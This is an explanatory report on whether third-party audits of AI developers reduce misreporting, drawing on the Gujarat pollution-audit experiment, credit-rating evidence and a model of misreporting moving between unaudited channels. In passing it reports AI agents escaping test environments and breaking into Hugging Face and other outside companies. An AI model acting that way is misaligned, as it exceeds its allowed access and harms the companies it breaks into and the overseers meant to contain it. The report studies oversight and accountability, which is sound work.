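# Third-party audits of AI developers: whether they reduce misreporting, and where misreporting moves

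## What AI developers report, who checks it, and what counts as misreporting

Most of what outsiders know about the most capable AI models comes from the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, choose which results to publish, and keep the records of how they train the models and use them in-house. In a third-party audit, an outside body with access to non-public information checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. Financial auditors have long done this for company accounts, but the practice is new in AI.

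Demand for outside evaluation grew quickly in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had started to receive access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

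The important questions about such checks are whether an audit makes the reports it covers more accurate, and whether misreporting then moves to reports that nobody audits. Even if auditors check a developer's test results closely, the developer could still be vague about how it uses its models in-house, and the public might end up no better informed.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between evaluation, verification and audit, terms that people in the field often use loosely. An evaluation measures or analyses a property of a model or of the organisation that runs it. The term usually means a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and the rest of this discussion uses it in that sense. Verification confirms whether a specific claim, such as a training compute figure, is true. An audit can include both.

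Suppose a developer announces that its model failed 95 of 100 tasks in a biology test. An outsider who gives the model a different biology test is evaluating it. If she obtains the logs and counts the failures, she is verifying the claim. An auditor would also ask whether the company tested the version it sold, whether it left out other tests it ran, and whether its own safety rules required a stricter test.

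It also matters who does the checking, and *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the conventional classes of audit. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone the customer hires examines them, usually to see whether they meet the contract. In a third-party audit, an "ostensibly independent" body examines them, typically under standards fixed beforehand. The independence is "ostensible" because a consultant whom the company picks and pays may still be called a third party. Raji and colleagues use "external" only for oversight by people with no direct employment or contractual tie to the company.

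By that stricter test, very little of the deep checking of AI developers is external, because outsiders need the developer's agreement to see anything confidential. Money is only part of the problem, and control over publication can matter as much. METR takes no payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though developers have given it model access and usage credits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that in early October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text.

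The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach fell short of the definition of an audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They were outsiders and saw confidential material, but answering a list of questions is narrower than holding a company to a standard.

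### Five reporting channels

A reporting channel is a kind of report that a developer makes about itself. The five channels that matter here differ a good deal in who could catch a misreport.

| Channel | Who writes it, and who reads it | What a misreport might look like | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Test teams write; the public, customers and regulators read | The best of ten runs appears as the typical result | Complete run logs; a repeat of the test on the same version |
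| Public releases | Product and policy staff write; users and customers read | The documentation describes one version while the company sells another | Version identifiers, release dates, answers from the live product |
| Internal deployment | Research and safety staff write; regulators and some evaluators read | "Limited research use" describes a model that writes much of the training code | Access logs, records of code changes, the share of computing that goes to in-house use |
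| Training compute | Engineers write; regulators and some evaluators read | The total leaves out a training run and so stays below a legal limit | Chip-hours, job schedules, electricity use |
| Governance records | Executives, safety staff and lawyers write; the board reads, and auditors sometimes | A safety sign-off carries a date earlier than the day someone wrote it | File histories, emails, interviews with staff |

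Most evaluation results reach the public in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Outsiders can repeat some of these tests, but seldom exactly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside party had reported a score. The developers' entries included 0.0% of the basic fields needed to reproduce the result, and the outsiders' entries included only 16.6%. A score reported without its settings may be true, but it is hard to check.

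Repeating a test also works only if the developer passes on the model's real answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who cheats by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small models as targets and small neural networks as auditors, then varied how much each auditor could see. Access to the target model's internal layers was decisive for catching the substitution. The targets were simple classifiers, so the result may not carry over to large language models, but it suggests that an auditor who sees only outputs would struggle to detect this kind of cheating.

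Public releases are the easiest channel to check, because the product is used by people who have no reason to protect the company. But users cannot see which changes the developer has made to a product while keeping its name the same.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release, so there is no released product to examine. The California Legislature's text of SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks for a description of such use. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither specifies what information to disclose. They propose some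 fairly concrete items, such as how long models work without human steering and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Such figures can be checked against logs, unlike a claim of "appropriate oversight". Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model shortly before release comes too late for risks that arise while the company is already using it.

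Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Some laws set a compute threshold above which their duties apply, which gives developers near the threshold a reason to undercount. Anthropic describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive and gives this as a reason to show its information to evaluators instead of the public. Of the five channels, compute leaves the most physical evidence, because a large training run needs chips and electricity regardless of what the developer reports. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that a developer measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail, so that others could judge whether the method could be adopted more widely.

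Governance records are a developer's documents of its safety decisions: sign-offs, risk reports, incident logs, board papers and successive versions of its safety framework. The framework, which sets out how the developer assesses and limits severe risks, is published, but the public sees little else. The best evidence of how a decision was made is often the account of someone who was present, so the choice of interviewees matters. Under OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research, one of its four assessors, OpenAI selects the staff the assessors may speak with, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

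### From honest error to false statement

Misreporting is a false, selective or materially incomplete account given to the public, a regulator or an auditor, whether or not it is deliberate. Concealment is deliberate misreporting. The invented examples below are ordered from most to least innocent.

- Honest error: an engineer mistypes a setting, the model gets half the attempts it should have had, and the company publishes a risk score that is too low.
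- Favourable choice of method: three ways of scoring a test are all defensible, and the company uses the one that makes the model look safest.
- Selective omission: the company runs eight tests for dangerous abilities and publishes the six with reassuring results.
- Late disclosure: an agent breaks into an outside server in March, the rules allow two weeks for a report, and the regulator hears of it in September.
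- False statement: the company writes that no agent has ever left its test environment, while its security team holds a report of an escape.

Selective omission deserves particular suspicion because every published sentence can be true. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Audit Cards* that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if it is reported selectively. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside bodies, from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly each described its context. The average score was 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for describing how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The scores don't show whether anyone meant to mislead.

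A report can be late only if it has a deadline, and often there is none. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises this category as including loss of control of a model only where it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach even though, according to Goyal and colleagues, it did not trigger the duty to report.

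Even the last example on the list does not prove that anyone lied, because the person who wrote the statement may never have seen the security team's report. An outsider can compare a statement with the facts, but intent depends on what particular people knew at the time, and the evidence for that is in the company's internal messages and its employees' memories. SB 53 allows for this uncertainty. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but according to a California Assembly analysis, an amendment exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

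California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows the same difficulty. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. But it alleges only that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of agents escaping in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, which leaves open whether the company chose to disregard the signs or failed to notice them. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Auditors are not yet much better able to settle such questions. Brundage and Dreksler's group made ruling out material deception the highest of its four levels of audit confidence, and they consider that level not yet feasible.

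### Detected misreports and true ones

Counting the misreports that audits find is an unreliable way to judge them, because the count can fall when auditors miss more misreports as well as when developers make fewer.

The published number of misreports can fall even if a developer has not become more honest. Suppose a developer makes 20 misreports in a year and auditors find half, so the published figure is 10. The next year it is 5. The developer may have become more honest and made only 10, of which auditors again found half. It may also have made 20 again and hidden them better, or the auditors may have had fewer days on site and searched less thoroughly.

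A developer can also lower the count of false statements by reporting less, since it then makes fewer statements that could be found false. This may be happening. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites figures from the 2026 AI Index showing that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 over two releases.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general makes a similar point in the suit, saying the "true extent" of OpenAI's violations is unknown. That is a litigant's claim, but the same reasoning applies to any developer. Testing whether audits work requires a measure of the truth that depends on neither the developer nor the auditor. One such measure is a backcheck, an unannounced second measurement that tests whether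 the auditor's report was true. For evaluation results, a separate team could rerun a random sample of the tests without warning.

Finding out where misreporting moves requires the same measure. Displacement is a rise in misreporting in an unaudited channel caused by an audit of another channel. The displacement ratio is the rise in the unaudited channel divided by the fall in the audited one. Suppose an audit of evaluation results cuts misreports there from 10 to 4, and misreports about internal deployment rise from 5 to 8 as a result. The ratio is (8 − 5) / (10 − 4) = 3/6 = 0.5. The rise offsets half of the improvement, and the total falls from 15 to 12. A ratio of 0 would mean that no misreporting moved, a ratio of 1 would mean that the total was unchanged, and a ratio above 1 would mean that the audit had increased misreporting, at least in number. A plain count gives a misdated memo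 the same weight as a hidden escape, so a serious estimate would also have to account for how much each misreport matters.

Poor detection biases this ratio, probably downwards. If auditors in the same example find every misreport in the channel they audit, but only one in three surfaces in the other channel, the true rise of 3 shows up as a rise of about 1. The measured ratio is then 1/6, or roughly 0.17, instead of 1/2. The audit appears to have displaced very little misreporting, mainly because most misreports in the other channel went undetected.

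Misreports about internal deployment might have risen without any audit, simply because the company began to use its models more. To separate this from the audit's effect, a researcher would want to compare the company with similar developers that were not audited. That comparison is difficult because there are few frontier developers, and two of the largest expanded outside access within about a month of each other.

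Direct evidence on AI developers is therefore thin. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that estimates whether audits make their reports more accurate or how much misreporting audits displace. The closest work is theoretical. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that puts its safety effort where an audit is most likely to notice, and tests the model only on synthetic data. The model deals with the displacement of harm, and the developer cannot tamper with the statistics the auditor receives, so it is at best related to the problem of false reports. To find measured effects, one has to look at industries with a longer history of auditing and ask how much of what happened there would apply to AI developers.

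## How an audit deters misreporting, and when the auditor tells the truth

An audit can improve a developer's reports by catching misreports and by discouraging the developer from making them. The second effect may well be larger, because a developer that doesn't know which records the auditor will open has a reason to be honest in every record she might open.

Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison between a gain and an expected loss. A deliberate misreport is worthwhile for a developer when G > p × F, where G is the gain from misreporting, p is the probability of getting caught and punished, and F is the loss from the punishment.

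Suppose a company's new model does badly on a safety test a week before launch. Reporting the result honestly would delay the launch and cost $20 million. If the company hides the result and gets caught, fines and lost customers will cost it $60 million. Hiding the result is therefore cheaper on average when the chance of getting caught is below one in three (20/60). At a 50% chance, hiding it costs $30 million on average, so honesty is cheaper. At a 20% chance, the average cost falls to $12 million, and the company saves an average of $8 million by hiding it.

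The calculation applies only to deliberate misreports. An engineer who mistypes a setting isn't weighing gains against penalties, though a company that fears penalties may pay someone to check her work. The calculation also treats the company as one person, but a manager may collect a bonus for launching on time while the shareholders pay the fine two years later. To that manager, p × F may look very small.

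### Four steps to a penalty

A company that misreports is punished only if four things happen in a row. The auditor has to look at the relevant records, see that something is wrong and say so in her report, and then a regulator, board or customer has to act on the report. If each step has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of punishment is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. In the example above, that makes the expected penalty $24.6 million, just enough to deter the company from misreporting.

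If the auditor reports only 40% of the problems she sees, perhaps because she wants the company's business next year, the product falls to about 0.20, the expected penalty falls to $12.3 million, and hiding the result is profitable again. Giving her access to every record, so that the probability of looking rises from 0.8 to 1, would raise the expected penalty only to $15.4 million, which is still too little. The government could instead raise the penalty to about $98 million, but it would usually make more sense to fix the weak step, which here is the auditor's reporting.

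The last step, acting on the audit report, can also be the weak one, and if nobody acts, the product is zero however good the auditors are. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports an argument by Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

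The auditor's report deserves the closest scrutiny because she, too, weighs the gains from misreporting against the risk of being caught. If her client chooses and pays her, she may lose next year's contract over an unwelcome finding, and other companies may hear that she is strict. A false report harms her only if somebody checks her work.

### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a scheme ordered by the state's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the regulator. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollution in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and send their readings to the regulator.

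The scheme's rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Yet the regulators, auditors and plants that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) interviewed for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore presumably not taking all the samples.

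With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they selected at random. In 2009 and 2010 the 233 treatment plants had audits on these terms:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which in the first year was 45,000 rupees. This was enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
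- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced backchecks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

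The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges took unannounced readings at some of these plants too, purely for research. The researchers could then compare the auditor's reading with one of the same pollutant, taken at the same place by somebody with no stake in the result.

The legal limit for dust in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of that limit, but only 19% of backcheck readings fell in that range. Auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the backchecks found 59%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. They also reported fewer very clean readings than the backchecks found. No plant would have wanted to hide those, so auditors were probably writing down safe numbers because it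 was cheaper than taking samples.

The new rules removed most of the false reporting. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, and a standard deviation (SD) measures how widely readings vary. The treatment figures in the last two rows are the control figures minus the estimated effect.

| Measure | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
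| Dust readings just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over backchecks, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Average audit reading minus average backcheck, all pollutants | −0.30 SD | −0.09 SD |

False compliance fell by about 23 percentage points, or 80%, though the dust readings show that some remained. Roughly 30% of plants failed to submit an audit in any given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When the researchers reweighted the data so that the plants that submitted audits resembled the full sample, the estimated fall was 19 points.

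The new terms seem to have made the same firms report more honestly, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors. Some firms worked in both groups at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), so the researchers could compare each of these firms with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treatment plant than at a control plant, while the simple comparison between groups gave 15 points. If the terms had only attracted more honest auditors, there should have been no difference within firms. The comparison also makes it unlikely that auditors became more honest because they were richer or knew that researchers were watching them, since either would have affected their reports at both kinds of plant. The evidence is weaker for the gap between audits and backchecks, for which the researchers had far fewer readings.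 The estimate within firms is then 0.15 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.10, so chance could explain it.

### Which part of the reform worked, and what the plants did

Nobody knows which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group received all four. With 473 plants, the researchers could not get useful estimates of each change's effect separately. They also expected the changes to depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not backchecked can take the money without doing better work. If auditors are backchecked but not randomly assigned, they can still win clients by being known as lenient. And if they had been randomly assigned at the old price, they could not have afforded the sampling.

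There is suggestive evidence that accuracy pay mattered, because it started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at treatment plants had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group at the start of the second year, but anything else that changed for those plants in January 2010 could have produced the same pattern. Higher pay alone seems a poor explanation. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while average pay rose by about 21,000, so honest auditors did not generally earn more after costs.

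Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water gets no further treatment, compared with a legal limit of 30.

The estimated fall in pollution is fairly sensitive to a few extremely dirty control plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

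This is roughly what the deterrence calculation predicts. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore raised the expected penalty mostly for the worst polluters, which were the plants that cleaned up.

The experiment is much less informative about displacement. The audits, the backchecks and the final survey covered the same water and air pollutants, so they can't be used to calculate a displacement ratio. The plants could have shifted waste into a form that no auditor sampled. They probably did not evade the audits by merely diluting their waste water, since its volume did not change, or by skipping audits, since plants in the treatment group submitted them about as often as those in the control group. The experiment also measured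 the auditors' readings and the plants' pollution, but not the plants' own statements. It is therefore strong evidence that auditors can become more truthful, but only indirect evidence about whether companies do.

### Financial auditors and credit ratings

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired the auditor directly. Finance is the best-known case. The evidence there is mostly about the direction of the bias, and none of it comes from an experiment like the one in Gujarat.

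Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and usually the borrower or the bank selling the debt pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues describe two studies of whether this arrangement affects ratings. In one, Griffin and Tang studied a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans that banks sell to investors. One team at the agency produced ratings for clients, and another monitored those ratings internally. The internal team's judgments were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Since both teams worked for the same agency, a general lack of competence there doesn't explain the gap.

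Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in the agencies' methods would not obviously explain that pattern. But the agencies were not assigned at random, and companies that bring an agency more business may differ in other ways, perhaps because they are larger or harder to rate.

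Governments have responded mainly by inspecting auditors and restricting their other work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed the auditors of American public companies under a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit, investigates firms and sets fines. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the proposal. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement for rating agencies to be paid upfront. That presumably made it harder for a bank to withhold the fee from an agency whose rating it disliked, but the bank could still choose another agency next time. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

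The Gujarat experiment suggests that inspection can improve auditors' reporting even when the client still chooses and pays them. Near the end of the experiment, auditors who had recently had a backcheck at one of their plants reported more accurately at control plants, where the old payment rules still applied. The researchers think these auditors had realised that backchecks could happen anywhere. They call this evidence tentative, and they had not chosen the control plants for these backchecks entirely at random.

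Di Tella and Schargrodsky, whom Duflo and colleagues also cite, studied hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires and found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Both results fit the idea that pay and inspection work better together, though a purchasing officer's job is quite different from an auditor's.

### Scholl, Freedman and the market for AI verifiers

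Most current proposals for AI auditing rely on private firms, but critics and supporters disagree about whether those firms should compete for clients. Andrew Freedman argues for competition in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*. He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes "independent verification organizations", private testers who would need a government licence or accreditation to check AI developers. Writing after the Supreme Court ruled that the US president can fire the heads of independent agencies at will, he argues that no agency can be safe from politics, so private testers should measure the risks and elected officials should decide what to do about them. The testers best at finding risks would keep the work, and any tester that lost its independence would lose its accreditation.

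Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that a market of this kind will favour speed and low cost. His main example is the credit rating agencies before 2008, which also had government certification. If an analyst refused a top rating, the bank could take its business to a competitor. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, whereas stricter ratings would have lost them market share immediately.

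Scholl also notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, faced a fine of only $745,000. Even if an accounting firm had a 41% chance of such a fine, the expected cost would be about $305,000, so a large enough client would be worth the risk unless the firm feared for its reputation. Scholl concedes that reputation can matter, since clients abandoned Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. But he says governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left.

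The control group in Gujarat supports Scholl. Its certified private auditors competed for business and could lose their certification for false reports, yet they filed false reports on a large scale. This is a problem for Freedman, whose main safeguard is the threat of losing accreditation. In Gujarat that threat meant little because hardly anyone checked the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but this reward was plainly too weak to prevent widespread false reporting.

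The treatment group's results count against the stronger version of Scholl's claim, that a marketplace of auditors will always put speed and cost first. The same private firms, in the same months, reported much more truthfully when plants could no longer choose them and somebody checked their work.

Scholl considers random assignment but objects that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science of AI testing. Random assignment in Gujarat did end the competition for clients, but the bonus scheme made auditors compete on accuracy by ranking them against each other. His objection still has some force because AI testers need to invent better methods, whereas Gujarat's auditors could rely on standard instruments and procedures.

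Another answer from supporters of licensed verifiers is to judge the verifiers by results. Fathom praised the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". This could work well for common failures, but catastrophes are too rare to judge verifiers by. Suppose a developer with a careful verifier has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a developer with a lenient one has a 3% chance. After five years, the careful verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one has an 86% chance. The government would learn very little from the record, and what it did learn would come after a disaster.

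Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, give a different reason for having verifiers at all. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies only when it reviewed its records months later, and the public learned of the break-ins because Anthropic chose to disclose them. They argue that no independent institution would have discovered the break-ins if Anthropic had kept quiet. This is a good argument for having outside verifiers, but it doesn't show that a verifier paid by the developer would report what it found.

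LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says that under most of the proposals, developers would select and pay their verifiers. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, OpenAI's plan would have developers retain their own auditor, while Anthropic's includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator. In this respect, Anthropic's plan is closer to the Gujarat reform. Fathom also accepts that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary checks "more naturally" than mandatory ones, and it wants checks for catastrophic risks to be mandatory. So on the risks that worry Scholl most, Fathom is less committed to competition than the exchange suggests.

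LawAI would require developers to carry liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims. This gives the insurer a direct reason to find out the truth, although not necessarily to publish it. But Freedman and Hadfield say insurers currently lack a trusted outside basis for evaluating catastrophic AI risks. If they are right, insurers may need independent verification before insurance can replace any of it.

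### Safety claims without a meter reading

The Gujarat reform depended on repeatable measurements, since two people with similar equipment can expect similar readings from the same pipe. Independent measurements of some things AI developers report, such as test scores and training compute, should also be similar.

Many safety claims are judgments that no instrument can settle. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would assess whether a developer has a framework that is adequate, when followed properly, for reducing catastrophic risk. Two honest and competent verifiers could disagree about the same framework. If a regulator paid one according to how closely her assessment matched the other's, she would earn the most by guessing what a typical colleague would say, and she would lose money by giving an unusual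 but correct warning.

Fathom says verifiers should examine the models with their own tools and methods, as well as confirming that developers are doing what they claim. Verifiers could then find dangers that the developer missed. But a verifier who designs a new test and interprets the result is harder to backcheck than one who counts failures in a log.

But a judgment usually rests on facts that can often be checked. Suppose a developer says its safeguards are adequate because testers attacked them for 400 hours and the filters blocked 98% of the attempts. Whether 98% is good enough is a matter of opinion, but a second team can check the hours and rerun a sample of the attacks. If the true figure is 80%, the first verifier will have to explain the discrepancy.

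Review by other professionals is the nearest substitute for a backcheck on the part of an audit that remains opinion. Partnership on AI recommends that the bodies overseeing AI auditors regularly assess their competence, run peer reviews and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. These measures might catch careless work, but they seem less likely to catch an auditor who has tilted a judgment slightly in a client's favour, because her reasoning can still look reasonable.

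Even checkable AI results vary by chance, as pollution does. The median backcheck at plants in the treatment group came ten days after the audit, so a single mismatch was weak evidence of false reporting. The researchers could be confident about false reporting in the control group because they had 566 matched pairs of readings and most of the errors were in the same direction. There are only a few frontier developers, and each might have one or two audits a year, so a backcheck would need to repeat many tests within each audit to distinguish a biased auditor from an unlucky one.

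An experiment with Google's Gemini in August 2026 came close to an independent measurement. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, the organisation behind the four levels of audit confidence, tested the model on questions that Google could not see and so could not prepare it for. Google, in turn, kept the model's internal parameters hidden from the testers. But the test still relied partly on trust in Google, and it lacked the second team that a true backcheck would need to check AVERI's own report.

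AI auditing also has fewer auditors to assign. Dozens of firms were available in Gujarat, but CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits, with no settled answer on who should fund them. A flat fee from a central pool would solve only part of the problem, because even unpaid evaluators such as METR depend on developers for access, and fear of losing access could influence a report much as fear of losing a fee does. Frequent reassignment would also waste time if each new auditor needed months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this for financial auditors and suggested assigning them to a client for longer than a year.

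Finally, Gujarat's regulator already had a record of acting on violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that went on to submit audits, and had cited roughly a quarter of them. Plants therefore had good reason to expect consequences once auditors began reporting truthfully. An AI developer would need a similar reason to expect consequences, and a voluntary audit with no penalty may not provide one.

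## How misreporting moves when only one channel is checked

The Gujarat experiment couldn't show whether misreporting moves, but economists have looked for this in customs, company tax, village road projects and financial accounts. In some of these cases most of the misreporting seems to have moved, and in others very little did, so it matters what determines how much moves.

A company that faces a check on one of its reports can switch to misreporting somewhere else. It can also correct the checked figure and offset the correction by changing an unchecked one. Switching usually takes some preparation, but offsetting may take only a few minutes with a spreadsheet.

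### Switching to another method

Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, models an importer who can evade customs duties in more than one way. The model carries over to an AI developer with little change. Suppose a developer would save $6 million on safeguards by making a new model look harmless. It could trim the results of its tests for dangerous abilities, or it could understate how widely its staff use the model in-house. The net benefit of either method is

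S·g − a·g² − F

- S is the stake, meaning what the developer gains if it falsifies every relevant report.
- g is the rate of cheating, meaning the share of those reports it falsifies.
- a is the variable cost. Because g is squared, doubling the rate of cheating quadruples this part of the cost, perhaps because large-scale cheating is much harder to hide.
- F is the fixed cost of getting started. For an importer this could be the cost of setting up a front company. For a developer it could be the cost of keeping some in-house use out of the normal logs.

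The developer raises g until a little more cheating would add no net benefit. This happens when S = 2ag, so the best rate of cheating is g* = S/(2a). At this rate, the net benefit is S²/(2a) − S²/(4a) − F = S²/(4a) − F.

Suppose that a = 4 and F = 0 for trimming test results, and that a = 5 and F = 0.5 for understating in-house use, with money in millions of dollars. With a stake of 6, the developer would trim 75% of its test results, for a net benefit of 36/16 = $2.25 million. Understating in-house use would net only 36/20 − 0.5 = $1.3 million. The developer therefore trims its test results and describes its in-house use honestly.

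Now an audit of the test results raises the variable cost of falsifying them from 4 to 12. If the developer had no alternative, it would cut its rate of cheating to 0.25 and gain $0.75 million. But it can gain $1.3 million by understating in-house use, so it falsifies 60% of those reports instead. Anyone who looked only at the test results would see the rate fall from 0.75 to zero and think the audit had fully succeeded. But the overall rate has fallen only from 0.75 to 0.60, and the displacement ratio is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8.

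Small changes in the numbers give quite different results:

| Stake | Variable cost of understating in-house use | Cheating before the audit | Cheating after the audit | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0.75, in test results | 0.60, in in-house use | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.375, in test results | 0.125, in test results | 0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 0.75, in test results | 0.86, in in-house use | 1.14 |

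With a stake of 3, the developer doesn't switch to understating in-house use, because doing so would result in a small loss (9/20 − 0.5 = −0.05). It still misreports test results, but much less.

When understating in-house use has a variable cost of 3.5, the audit leads the developer to cheat more. Before the audit, this method was worth $2.07 million, slightly less than trimming test results, and only its fixed cost made it worth less. The audit pushes the developer to switch methods and pay that fixed cost, after which cheating on a large scale costs less than it did with trimming. In this model, an audit can increase the rate of cheating only if the alternative has a higher fixed cost and a lower variable cost than the method the audit targets.

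More generally, the developer switches when its stake exceeds 2√(a₁a₂(F₂ − F₁)/(a₁ − a₂)), where a₁ and F₁ are the audited method's costs after the audit and a₂ and F₂ are the alternative's costs. In the original example, this threshold is about 4.1, so a developer with a stake of 6 switches and one with a stake of 3 doesn't.

The model also implies that a stricter audit can be worse than a lenient one. If the audit had raised the variable cost of trimming test results only to 6.9, the developer would have kept trimming them, at a rate of about 0.43. The strict audit eliminates false test results but leaves an overall misreporting rate of 0.60. Nobody has measured these costs for an AI developer, so the numbers are only illustrative, but the possibility is worth taking seriously when people propose very deep audits of a single channel.

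In this strongly simplified model, each importer brings in a fixed amount of goods and uses one method at a time. Yang justifies the single method in a fuller version, where the risk depends on the total amount of smuggling and the alternative is expensive to set up. A developer might well use both methods a little, which would make displacement more gradual.

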